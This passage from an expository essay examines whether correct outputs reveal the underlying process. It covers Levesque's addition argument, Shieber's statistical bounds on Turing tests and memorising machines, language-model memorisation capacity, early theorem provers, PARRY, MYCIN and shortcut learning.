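5. The left-hand column holds 4, 8 and 3. They take the total to 005, then 013, then 016.
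6. No columns remain, so the user writes 016 in front of the 8. The answer is 0168, or 168.

Each digit takes three look-ups, so this sum takes eighteen. A version of Book A for three two-digit numbers would need a million entries. To add twenty 10-digit numbers, Book B takes 600 look-ups in the same hundred-entry table.

### Why the user of Book B adds

Levesque held that someone who follows Book B "is literally adding the numbers". Most people learned to add by a similar procedure. Book B's user looks up the sums of single digits, but children also memorise that 8 × 7 is 56, and nobody concludes that they can't multiply. The user may not realise that the procedure is addition. Levesque compared this to Bob, who knows how to speak Alice's first language because he speaks French, but has no idea that French is her first language.

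The size of the table does not distinguish the two books. Levesque described a Book D, which uses a hundred-by-hundred table to handle two columns at a time, and a Book C, which relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of 10-digit numbers. He counted both as addition because both break a long list into smaller sums and combine the results. But if the task were only to add two 10-digit numbers, and the user consulted the device once, he would not say the user knew how to add.

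He explained the difference as a "courtesy". Strictly, Book B covers only lists of twenty 10-digit numbers. People credit its user with knowing how to add because they can see how easily the procedure extends to lists of any length, whereas Book A's method doesn't extend beyond what the book contains.

Book A can't exist and Book B teaches addition, but Levesque saw that some more devious book might give correct totals without either storing them or adding. He excluded calculators and telephone calls to friends. Without enough memory to look up the answer, he argued, the user has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If a procedure does this, uses no other source of information and works for any list, people would call it addition, however strange it looked. He gave multiplication as a precedent, since everyone uses the word for two very different methods.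 The school method takes on the order of *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers, while the method Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 takes on the order of *n*^1.585, or roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million for thousand-digit numbers.

This deals with the devious book partly by definition. Levesque gives a good reason to think a person who gets the totals right is using some general method that works on parts of the numbers. He does not show which method, and no one could tell Book B from Book D by the totals alone.

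Levesque's case against Searle is weaker, because he concedes that Book B could use invented symbols in place of digits, so that its user wouldn't know they stood for numbers. That user would be following rules about shapes, like Searle in the room. Levesque says the user knows how to add, which is reasonable if knowing how to add is a skill. But Searle was asking whether the man in the room knows what the symbols mean, and Book B's user doesn't.

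Levesque extended his result to Chinese by arguing that if nobody can fake something as simple as a long sum, it is "ludicrous" to think that anybody could fake an unrestricted conversation. Conversation is far more complex than addition, but a remark has many acceptable replies instead of one correct answer, and ELIZA's users accepted "Please go on". Levesque required the conversation to be natural, cooperative and as long as necessary, which would defeat ELIZA. But an argument about addition can't establish whether such a conversation would defeat every compact procedure that lacks understanding.

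### Testing as statistical proof

Levesque's argument assumes that the person in the room gets every possible sum right, but a real examiner sees only a sample of answers. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber asked how much a sample can establish about the inputs nobody tried.

He borrowed the idea of an *interactive proof* from theoretical computer science. Suppose Peter claims to know that two large diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, scrambles the positions of its dots and asks Peter which one she started from. He will always be right if the diagrams differ and he can tell them apart, but he can only guess if they are the same diagram drawn in two ways. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row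 is about 1 in a million. Victoria can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes by repeating the test, though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

A test can establish a general capacity by sampling inputs at random. Shieber compared this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region, where the board stands for all possible inputs and the red region for those the system gets right. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the red region probably covers more than half of the board.

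To make this exact, suppose that a system is right on only half of all inputs. On *k* inputs drawn at random it will make about *k*/2 mistakes. To get more than three quarters right, it has to make fewer than *k*/4, which is half the expected number. A standard theorem about random counts, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of so much luck:

chance of scoring above three quarters < e^(−*k*/16)

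Here e is about 2.718. A system that is right on less than half of all inputs has an even smaller chance. The formula gives a chance of 1 in 518 for 100 items, 1 in 139 million for 300, and 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000.

Shieber puts the chance of a false positive on a 300-item test at 1 in 10¹⁰ and says that testing all of humanity should produce none. His formula doesn't give that figure, and would allow nearly 60 false positives among eight billion people. The error is harmless because the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance. For a system that is right on exactly half of all inputs, the true chance of scoring above 75% is about 1 in 11 million on 100 items and far below 1 in 10¹⁰ on 300.

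A standard of 50% is low, and a higher one needs more items. Shieber's general formula allows, for example, a standard of 80% with a pass mark of 90%, but the ceiling on a weak system's chance of passing is then e^(−*k*/40) for *k* items, which is still 8% after a hundred. Random testing cannot show that a system is right on *every* input, however many items it uses. The formula also does not give the chance that a system that has passed is weak, which is different from the chance that a weak system passes.

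### How long a memorising machine could last

Shieber used the sampling result to answer Block. A machine can store replies to a thousand conversations if its programmers know in advance which ones the judge will try. But if random testing shows that a machine can handle half of all possible conversations, it could do so from memory only by storing replies for that half, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber therefore adopted a *compactness* condition much like Dennett's amendment. Under this condition, sensible replies to whatever anyone says are enough for intelligence, provided that the storage they need doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

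Shieber agreed with Block that such a condition concerns the process, and that Block's machine is logically possible. But he thought a conversation could reveal whether a system meets the condition, given a very weak assumption about physics.

A 2007 estimate held that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ *bits*, or yes-or-no facts. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more possible conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, than a lookup table the size of the universe could hold. People speak that many words in less than a minute. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, exceeding the table's capacity would take about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

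A table as large as the universe would also be useless in conversation, since a signal from a distant entry would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, took this delay into account, which made the size and age of the universe irrelevant. His calculations give the longest test that a memorising machine could pass under different assumptions:

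| Where the machine keeps its table | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but only where signals can arrive in time | about 27 seconds |
| The same, with a stricter limit based on surface area | about 18 seconds |
| A ball with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

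In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber put the limit at "no more than a few seconds". Only the last row fits that description, but even half a minute is too short for a serious Turing test. The limits are also very hard to raise, because each second of speech carries about 17 bits and so multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. By the first row's method, a universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds to the limit.

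The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) shared Block's verdict on such machines and proposed a similar requirement, that the machine's memory be within an order of magnitude of a human's. With this rule, the examiner wouldn't need any assumptions about the universe.

None of this affects Block's claim about what intelligence is. Shieber did not claim to have proved that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, only to have rebutted one argument against that view, and he said that other arguments might succeed. His compactness condition would also need to be defended as a definition of intelligence, because it excludes only one unintelligent process.

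### What a random test leaves open

Shieber's bound depends on drawing the items independently and at random from the whole range of inputs. This is easy for addition, because a computer can generate random numbers, but hard even to define for conversation, because nearly all random strings of letters are gibberish. The examiner has to draw from things people might really say, and somebody has to decide what those are. Shieber noted that a real judge chooses each question based on earlier answers, which can expose a weak system faster than random questions would. This is true of a skilled judge, but the bound doesn't apply when the judge chooses questions this way.

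Benchmarks rarely come close to meeting the requirement. People who build them usually write or collect questions that are easy to mark, and many of the questions may share a pattern. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions built from ten templates, and a system that can handle one question from a template can handle every question from it. The examiner has then made only ten draws, and the ceiling for ten draws is 54%, compared with 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ for a thousand. The examiner learns even less if the system's training data included the questions.

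Someone who only reads the transcript of a test also can't tell how the judge chose the questions. A judge who keeps to topics that the program handles well can produce an impressive transcript, which Shieber called a "cooked demo", and it looks the same as one from an honest test. Shieber also turned the method of Block's chess player, Jones, into a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once. This program and Levesque's ban on telephone calls both illustrate that the argument from memory works only if the examiner knows everything that the system can consult. A language model connected to a search engine, for example, can draw on far more storage than its own.

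A perfectly random test can also pass a system that uses a shortcut. Suppose the people outside the Summation Room ask only whether the twenty numbers total more than 100 billion. The person inside can count the numbers whose first digit is 5 or higher and answer yes if there are more than ten. This method is right for about 83% of all possible lists, so on a few hundred random lists the person will almost certainly score above three quarters. Shieber's conclusion that they have a general capacity to answer this question on more than half of all inputs will then be correct. But they will have answered without adding any of the numbers or using an enormous table.

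The shortcut works because the person only has to answer yes or no. It would be useless if they had to write out all twelve digits of the total. Examiners can therefore make shortcuts harder to find by asking for answers that a system is unlikely to get right by estimating, and by setting the pass mark near 100%. But limiting memory doesn't help rule out shortcuts, since a shortcut may use less memory than the proper method.

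### How much a language model can memorise

Shieber had to use physics to limit the memory of his imaginary machine, but researchers can measure how much a language model stores in its *parameters*, the settings that training adjusts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the number of sequences grew, the amount that each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits of computer memory instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

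Later measurements are lower. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets, with signs of levelling off. They also report that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width. This does not defeat arguments from limited memory, because the result leaves out the table in which the model keeps a row of numbers for every name, and at the largest size this table held 99% of the parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of models.

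All these figures measure how much models stored after a particular kind of training, so better training might store more. But a model can't store more information than fits in the file that holds its parameters. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits.

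We can use these numbers to apply Levesque's argument to a real system. A table with the sum of every pair of four-digit numbers has 100 million entries of at most 15 bits each. That is 1.5 billion bits, about 5% of what the model could memorise, so correct sums of four-digit numbers can't rule out a table. For five-digit numbers, the table needs about 180 billion bits. Storing each pair in only one order and learning only half of those pairs would reduce this to 45 billion bits, which is still more than the measured capacity. For six-digit numbers, even this reduced table needs about 5 trillion bits and wouldn't fit in the file.

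So if the model, without a calculator, gets more than three quarters of a few hundred random six-digit sums right, it is almost certainly not reading them from a table. It must be using some regularity of addition. Testing a larger model this way requires only slightly longer numbers. Each extra digit makes the table more than a hundred times as large, so two more digits are enough to compensate for a thousand times as many parameters. When a developer keeps the number of parameters secret, outsiders have to estimate it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a way to do so from the number of facts a model knows.

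By the same arithmetic, a language model cannot simply be a copy of its training text. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that such models process, and its capacity comes to about one bit for every 500 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that when they trained models on real text, predictions of new text began to improve only once the training text exceeded what the model could store. One theory they mention is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages. Levesque makes a similar point about the person in the room, who needs a method because the table won't fit. In Morris and colleagues' largest training sets, from which they had removed duplicates, the models could complete passages from the training text about as often as passages outside it, so even a word-for-word completion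 was not good evidence of memorisation.

Limits on memory can't rule out that a model has memorised a benchmark, because benchmarks are small. The answer key to a thousand questions with four options each contains 2,000 bits, which at the measured rate would take fewer than 600 parameters. The full text of the questions, at a thousand characters each and one bit per character, would take about 280,000 parameters, or 0.0035% of the model. Limits on memory can rule out memorisation only when the range of possible problems is much larger than the model could store and the examiner draws from that whole range.

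Basareh and colleagues also used the size of a model as evidence about its process. In some of their sets, the facts followed rules. For example, if A was the sibling of B, then B was the sibling of A, or one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". In sets of 360 facts or more, a model could be smaller and still learn these facts than if it had to learn the same number of random ones, which suggests that it was using the rules and not storing every fact separately. But this happened only when the researchers tuned many details of the training. With less tuning, the models had to be as large for these facts as for random ones. Both kinds of training produced models that answered every question correctly, so the researchers could not have detected the difference from the answers alone.

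## Early programs that reached the same results by different procedures

In the late 1950s, two computer programs proved the same theorems of logic by quite different procedures. Both procedures were published, so nobody had to infer them from the results. The programs are therefore a good test of the idea that a program that succeeds at something people find hard must be doing it roughly as people do.

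### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the earlier program, the Logic Theorist. It searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems concern the words "not", "or" and "implies", and are about as hard as problems in school geometry.

The program starts with a theorem to prove, a few axioms, and any theorems it has already proved. It mostly works backward from the target, and tries four methods in a fixed order:

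1. *Substitution* looks for a known theorem that becomes the target when other expressions replace its letters.
2. *Detachment* looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" in which B matches the target. The program then tries to prove A.
3. *Forward chaining* applies when the target is "A implies C". The program finds a known theorem "A implies B" and tries to prove "B implies C".
4. *Backward chaining* finds a known "B implies C" and tries to prove "A implies B".

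Theorem \*2.45 of *Principia* states that not-(P or Q) implies not-P. The program cannot prove this by substitution, so it tries detachment. An earlier theorem, \*2.16, states that (A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A). Replacing A with P and B with "P or Q" turns the second half of \*2.16 into the target. The program then has to prove only the first half, that P implies (P or Q), which is an earlier theorem, \*2.2.

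The finished proof is short, but the program took about 12 minutes to find it. Most of its work was on candidates that led nowhere. To try fewer of these, the program compares rough descriptions of the target and each known theorem, such as how many different letters they contain, and attempts substitution in only about a tenth of the theorems. This comparison is a heuristic because it can discard a theorem that would have helped.

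*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reported that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon regarded this success as the most important evidence that the program resembled a person solving the same problems. They knew the standard objection that similar results do not imply similar processes. They replied that they had specified processes sufficient to find the proofs, and that nobody else had specified a plausible alternative. The only fully specified alternatives were exhaustive searches, and the main one they had devised would need "hundreds or even thousands of years" for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

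This is an argument to the best explanation, and the only rival that Newell and colleagues had weighed was exhaustive search.

### Wang's program

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program at IBM that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of which went on reading cards and printing. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, described how it works. Each line of a proof has an arrow with statements on either side. The line holds if, whenever everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. The program finds the leftmost "not", "or" or other connective, and applies the one rule that removes it. For \*2.45, the lines are:

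| Line | How the program gets it |
|---|---|
| not-(P or Q) → not-P | The theorem, with an arrow for its main "implies" |
| → not-P, P or Q | A "not" on the left goes, and its statement moves to the right |
| P → P or Q | A "not" on the right goes, and its statement moves to the left |
| P → P, Q | An "or" on the right becomes two separate statements |

No connectives remain, and P is on both sides of the arrow. The last line must therefore hold, and so must the theorem.

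The same procedure can also show that a statement is false. Reversing the theorem gives the claim that not-P implies not-(P or Q). Removing the two "nots" turns this into the line P or Q → P. Each possibility in an "or" on the left needs its own check, so the line splits into P → P and Q → P. The first holds, but the second fails when Q is true and P is false, which is a counterexample to the claim.

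Wang's program never has to choose a promising theorem or backtrack from a dead end. It proved \*2.45 in about three seconds, including printing, and \*2.31 in six. The Logic Theorist had stopped without a proof of \*2.31 after 23 minutes. Wang's computer was somewhat faster than the one that ran the Logic Theorist, but not nearly fast enough to account for these differences. In all, the program proved more than 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia* in under three minutes of actual calculation.

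### What Wang refuted and what he left standing

Newell and colleagues had argued that heuristics must explain the Logic Theorist's success because the known alternative was far too slow. Wang produced a fast alternative without such heuristics, and complained that it was "hardly just" to prove the superiority of heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. After his result, proving these theorems was no longer strong evidence that a program, or a person, had used selective search.

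Newell's group wanted proofs that started from the axioms of *Principia* and used its rules of inference, and Wang did not show that exhaustive search was practical under those rules. The group already knew about truth tables, which test a statement under every combination of true and false, but had set them aside because a truth table isn't a proof of that kind. Wang's program doesn't use the axioms either, but treats them as more theorems to prove. He replied that it was hard to see why his proofs were less acceptable, which is fair if the aim is to establish the theorems.

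Wang also explained why his rules make the problem easier. To prove B by detachment, a program has to find some A such that both A and "A implies B" are theorems, and A can be of any length. Under Wang's rules, every line consists of parts of the line before it, so there is a limited amount to examine and the program always finishes. Wang, not the program, did the clever work of changing the problem into one that needs very little searching.

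Wang's method can need up to 2^(*k*+1) − 1 lines for a statement with *k* connectives, so each extra connective can double the work. One theorem in which "if and only if" occurs 13 times needed about 16,000 lines and nearly half an hour. Wang expected strategies to be useful in harder parts of mathematics, where no efficient general procedure exists, and suggested that those of Newell's group might find "a less wasteful place of application" there.

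In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt thinks that Wang and Newell's group had different objectives. Wang wanted an efficient way of finding proofs and could choose any rules that helped, while Newell's group wanted to know how people might solve the problems that Whitehead and Russell had set themselves. According to Pratt, a critic of the group's psychological claims would have to show either that people do not reason heuristically or that they use different heuristics from the program's. Wang's timings show neither. But the Logic Theorist's success, which Newell's group had presented as their best evidence, doesn't show that people use the program's heuristics.

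### Order, hints and thinking aloud

Newell and colleagues had other evidence, and Wang's program makes it more interesting. They tested the Logic Theorist on theorem \*2.12 in three conditions:

| What the program had in memory | Result on \*2.12 |
|---|---|
| The axioms and the earlier theorems it had proved | Proof in about 10 seconds |
| The axioms only | No proof |
| The axioms and one earlier theorem, \*2.03 | Proof in 15 minutes |

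The third condition in effect gives the program a hint. People also find a problem easier when they have already solved the intermediate steps, and a hint sometimes lets them solve a problem they otherwise could not. Wang's program proves every theorem from scratch, so neither the order of the problems nor a hint would affect it. Wang's procedure may be good at proving theorems, but if people are sensitive to both order and hints, it is a poor account of how people prove them.

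This does not make the Logic Theorist a good account of human problem solving, because almost any procedure that reuses earlier results will depend on which results it has. The paper describes the effects as "easily reproduced in the laboratory with humans", but it reports no experiment in which people attempted the same theorems, and it states that a more precise test would have to wait for new work.

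Extra knowledge could also slow the program down. It took about 45 minutes to prove \*2.48 with all the earlier theorems available, because it explored so many dead ends, but only 15 minutes with just the axioms and \*2.16. Newell and colleagues compared this with what psychologists call *set*, a readiness to respond in a particular way, which can keep someone from noticing an easier solution. They listed several other signs of set in the program, such as looking only for substitutions until it had run out of them. They admitted that quite different processes produced these signs. This weakens the comparison, because a human effect with the same name might come from yet another process.

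A record of the steps leading to an answer can be much more informative than the time taken to reach it. Newell and colleagues had the Logic Theorist print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, and proposed to compare such printouts with what people say when they think aloud. They distinguished thinking aloud from theorising about one's own mind. Muttering "that won't work, I'll try the other rule" is a form of behaviour, like circling an answer, and the psychologist still has to infer the process that produced the words. This is easier with a machine, because the programmers can check exactly how the printout corresponds to the program's internal steps.

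Newell and Simon made such a comparison with their next program, the General Problem Solver, which they described in *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961). The program compares what it has with what it wants, picks out a difference, and looks for a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule doesn't yet apply, making it apply becomes a new goal. For instance, the program might have to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It would proceed as follows:

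1. R is on the wrong side. A rule for swapping the two sides of an "and" gives "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The bracket contains "implies" where the goal has "or". A rule for replacing one with the other gives "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping the two sides of the "or" gives "(Q or P) and R".

Newell and Simon gave a student similar problems and a list of rules, without explaining what the symbols meant, and recorded what the student said while working. They then compared this record with the program's printed steps. In many places the student mentioned the same difference, tried the same rule and ran into the same obstacle as the program. They diverged in others, such as when the student applied a rule to both halves of an expression and then said it should have been applied only to the left half, because the program had no way to revise such a decision.

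A detailed match of this kind is much less likely to happen by accident than a correct final answer. But Newell and Simon had used people's spoken records to design the program, which made a match with those records more likely. There was also no agreed way to score a match. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) quote Newell's admission that a person could judge each instance, but that no technique existed for measuring the comparisons or summarising a large number of them.

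### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure on the same representations. The terms are older than his book. *Explanations and Models* (1973), a draft chapter by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, already distinguishes matching what a system does from matching how it does it, and cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work of 1968.

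Whether two systems are weakly equivalent depends on what counts as output. On the 38 theorems that both programs proved, the Logic Theorist and Wang's program gave the same verdict, "this is a theorem", but printed different proofs. This is a reason to examine more than the verdict when looking for evidence about process.

Michael Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* lists three main kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: the relative difficulty of different problems, the errors a system makes, and the intermediate states it passes through. Two small programs that add single digits illustrate each kind. One counts up from the larger number by the smaller. The other goes through ten. For 8 + 5, it finds that 8 needs 2 more to make ten, takes 2 from the 5 to leave 3, and adds 3 to ten. Both programs give 13.

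| Evidence | Counting up | Going through ten |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difficulty | 8 + 5 takes five counts, 9 + 2 only two | Both sums take the same three steps |
| A typical error on 8 + 5 | 12 or 14, from losing count by one | 15, from forgetting to take 2 away from the 5 |
| Intermediate states on 8 + 5 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2 and 3, then 10 + 3 |

A psychologist could look for the same evidence in a child. If the child takes longer over 8 + 5 than over 9 + 2, is often wrong by one, and whispers "nine, ten, eleven", they are probably counting. When comparing the child with a computer, the psychologist should look at the pattern of times across problems rather than the times themselves, because a computer may carry out either procedure a million times faster than a child.

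Each kind of evidence can mislead. A programmer can add delays that a program doesn't need, as McDermott did when he included the timing of every keystroke in his imaginary lookup table. People's response times may reflect what they know about the task. In some experiments, people who imagined scanning across a map took longer when the places were farther apart, and some psychologists concluded that they were inspecting something like a picture in the head. Pylyshyn argued that they were instead reproducing what they knew about real scanning. When experimenters asked people to imagine a light going off in one place and coming on in another, distance no longer affected the time. He concluded that an effect can't reveal the mind's basic operations if it changes with people's beliefs or their understanding of the task.

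Even when a program makes the same errors as people, its procedure can remain in doubt. In 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to put English verbs into the past tense. As it learned, its performance changed much as children's does. They concluded that children might produce the past tense without representing any rules. Dawson objects that they did not examine how the trained network worked, so they had no direct evidence that it lacked rules. The resemblance was a good reason to take the network seriously as a model, but a rule-based program might have shown the same pattern of learning.

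Pylyshyn was interested in strong equivalence because he wanted to test theories about human minds. A program that works differently from people may still be intelligent, as Block's Martians were meant to show. Wang thought the difference might even be useful, because a machine that can handle far more detail than a person might find surprising results by taking steps people are not used to. Strong equivalence would, however, be impressive evidence that a program is intelligent. If the program used the same procedure and representations as a person who was thinking, anyone who called only the person intelligent would have to point to something besides the processing.

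### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Colby's own program, PARRY, shows how difficult it is to infer a program's process from a convincing performance. He and his colleagues at Stanford wrote it to imitate a paranoid patient in a typed psychiatric interview. The 1971 version classifies each of the interviewer's remarks as malevolent, benevolent or neutral by looking for particular words and patterns. It keeps three numbers, labelled "anger", "fear" and "mistrust". An insult raises anger, a threat raises fear, and either one raises mistrust. Friendly and neutral remarks lower all three. PARRY then picks a ready-made reply from a list that suits the topic and the current numbers.

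Colby and colleagues asked eight psychiatrists to interview one real paranoid patient and one version of PARRY by teletype, without telling them that either might be a program. The psychiatrists rated how paranoid each one seemed on a scale from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists, who also didn't know about the program, rated transcripts of the same interviews. They also rated transcripts from patients who were not paranoid, and almost all of those ratings were zero, so they weren't simply calling everyone who used a teletype paranoid.

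Of the 41 psychiatrists, 15 rated PARRY as the more paranoid of the pair, 20 chose the patient, and 6 gave a tie. PARRY therefore came out ahead in 43% of the comparisons that were not ties, close enough to half for Colby and colleagues to call the simulation a success. But they had used two versions of the program, and the results look different when separated:

| Version of PARRY | PARRY rated more paranoid | Tie | Patient rated more paranoid |
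|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with delusions about the Mafia | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak, with only hints of suspicion | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The psychiatrists usually found the strong version more paranoid than the patients and the weak version less so. Colby and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the program's settings worked as intended. It also means the overall figure was near half only because the two differences cancelled out.

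The design also helped PARRY because one of the researchers read each message from the interviewer first and retyped anything misspelt. The psychiatrists, like ELIZA's users, also found reasons for replies that made little sense. When one asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY answered, "No one has any power over gangsters." The psychiatrist called this a non sequitur, but thought that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Because a paranoid patient might plausibly evade questions, evasiveness could hide PARRY's frequent failures to recognise them. But three clinicians who interviewed early versions diagnosed brain damage, and Colby's group traced the diagnosis to the program's poor grasp of what people typed.

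In a second study, the judges knew that one interview in each pair was with a program. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They then sent the same pairs to 100 members of a professional society for computer scientists, in case experience with programs would help. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

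Both groups did about as well as chance. But with only 41 judges, the true proportion of psychiatrists who could identify the patient might be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The judges also couldn't ask questions and only read interviews by eight other psychiatrists. Colby and Hilf had not told these interviewers about the program, to keep them from asking irrelevant questions. Turing's interrogator would have asked those "irrelevant" questions. Colby and Hilf said that PARRY would fail if expert judges could conduct the interviews themselves.

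Rating scales also revealed differences that the yes-or-no question had missed. Colby (1974), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, reported that independent raters scored a newer version at 5.48 out of 9 for understanding language, compared with 7.42 for the patients. He also answered the complaint that the replies sounded paranoid only because somebody had written them that way. When a program picked from those replies at random, psychiatrists rated its thought disorder at 5.94 out of 9, compared with 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for the patients. PARRY's rules for choosing a reply therefore contributed something beyond the replies themselves, though the ratings don't show that patients choose their words by similar rules.

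One of the ten criticisms of PARRY was that it could match the behaviour of paranoid patients without having the same mechanisms. Colby had never claimed otherwise, and he replied that this was "so true as to be an A-I truism". He regarded the mechanisms as guesses to be tested by further predictions. His theory held that paranoid thinking serves to ward off humiliation, so it predicted that patients would become less paranoid if therapists made them less sensitive to humiliation. Such a result would have been far better evidence for the theory than another set of transcripts.

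### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote MYCIN, another Stanford program, in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It did not need to pass for a person. It contained several hundred rules of the form "if these facts hold, then there is some evidence for this conclusion". MYCIN worked backward through these rules from the question of treatment, prompting the doctor for facts as needed.

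Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten patients with meningitis. One was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a trainee specialist, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside experts on meningitis then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that any had come from a computer, which gave each prescriber 80 judgements.

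| Prescriber | Judgements that found the treatment acceptable |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| The five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Treatment the patients actually received | 57.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two judgements out of 80, so the study doesn't show that it was better. It does show that MYCIN's advice on these ten cases was about as good as a specialist's. Because the grading was blind, the experts' attitudes towards computers couldn't affect the scores. The low scores also show how much the experts disagreed about correct treatment, since they rejected even the best prescriber's advice a third of the time.

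Doctors could also ask MYCIN why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules involved. These explanations reported what the program had actually done. William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students but found them insufficient. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he showed that they left out much of the knowledge that justified them.

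One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and permanently stains the teeth. The doctors who helped write the rules knew this reason, but MYCIN had only the age and the prohibition. Another rule linked alcoholism with certain bacteria, but first checked that the patient was an adult, so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule did not record that small children are rarely alcoholics, and MYCIN avoided the question only because someone had put the age condition first.

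Quite unlike the lookup table in Block's machine, MYCIN combined rules to deal with patients its developers had never seen, and its advice satisfied experts who had no reason to favor it. But it had no way to detect when a rule no longer made sense. A doctor who knows why the tetracycline rule exists can also see when to break it, for example if a child may die without the drug and nothing else will work. MYCIN could not work this out because it had no information about teeth.

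## Shortcuts, memorised answers and tests that vary the problem

Clancey found what MYCIN's rules left out by reading them. Researchers can't read a neural network's rules this way, so they often discover that a network has learned the wrong rule only when they change the problem and it stops answering correctly.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the usual test items but is not the rule the task was meant to require. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the layout changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the shortcut of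 going by position instead of shape.

At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures from the same source can't show which rule the network uses, even if there are a million of them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort rules by how far they carry:

| Kind of rule | Training items | New items from the same source | Items that differ in a systematic way |
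|---|---|---|---|
| Fits only the training items, as a memorised list does | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shortcut | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Intended rule | Right | Right | Right |

Unlike a memorised answer, a shortcut works on items that are new to the system, as long as they share the accidental feature it depends on.

A shortcut can also be a good way to complete a task. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had appeared to be using fine colour vision, which was surprising because rats barely see colour. They could navigate the maze, and the experimenters were wrong only about which ability it tested.

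Heuristics also differ from shortcuts. The Logic Theorist's rough comparisons could make it miss a proof, but they could not make it accept a false one, because it needed an exact match before printing a proof. A shortcut has no such check. Whether a method counts as a shortcut still depends on what the task was meant to require, which Geirhos and colleagues admit depends on who is judging. Looking for grass is a sensible way to find cows in a farmer's photo album, but it is a shortcut if the task is to recognise cows, and a photo of a cow on a beach will reveal it.

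### The horse detector

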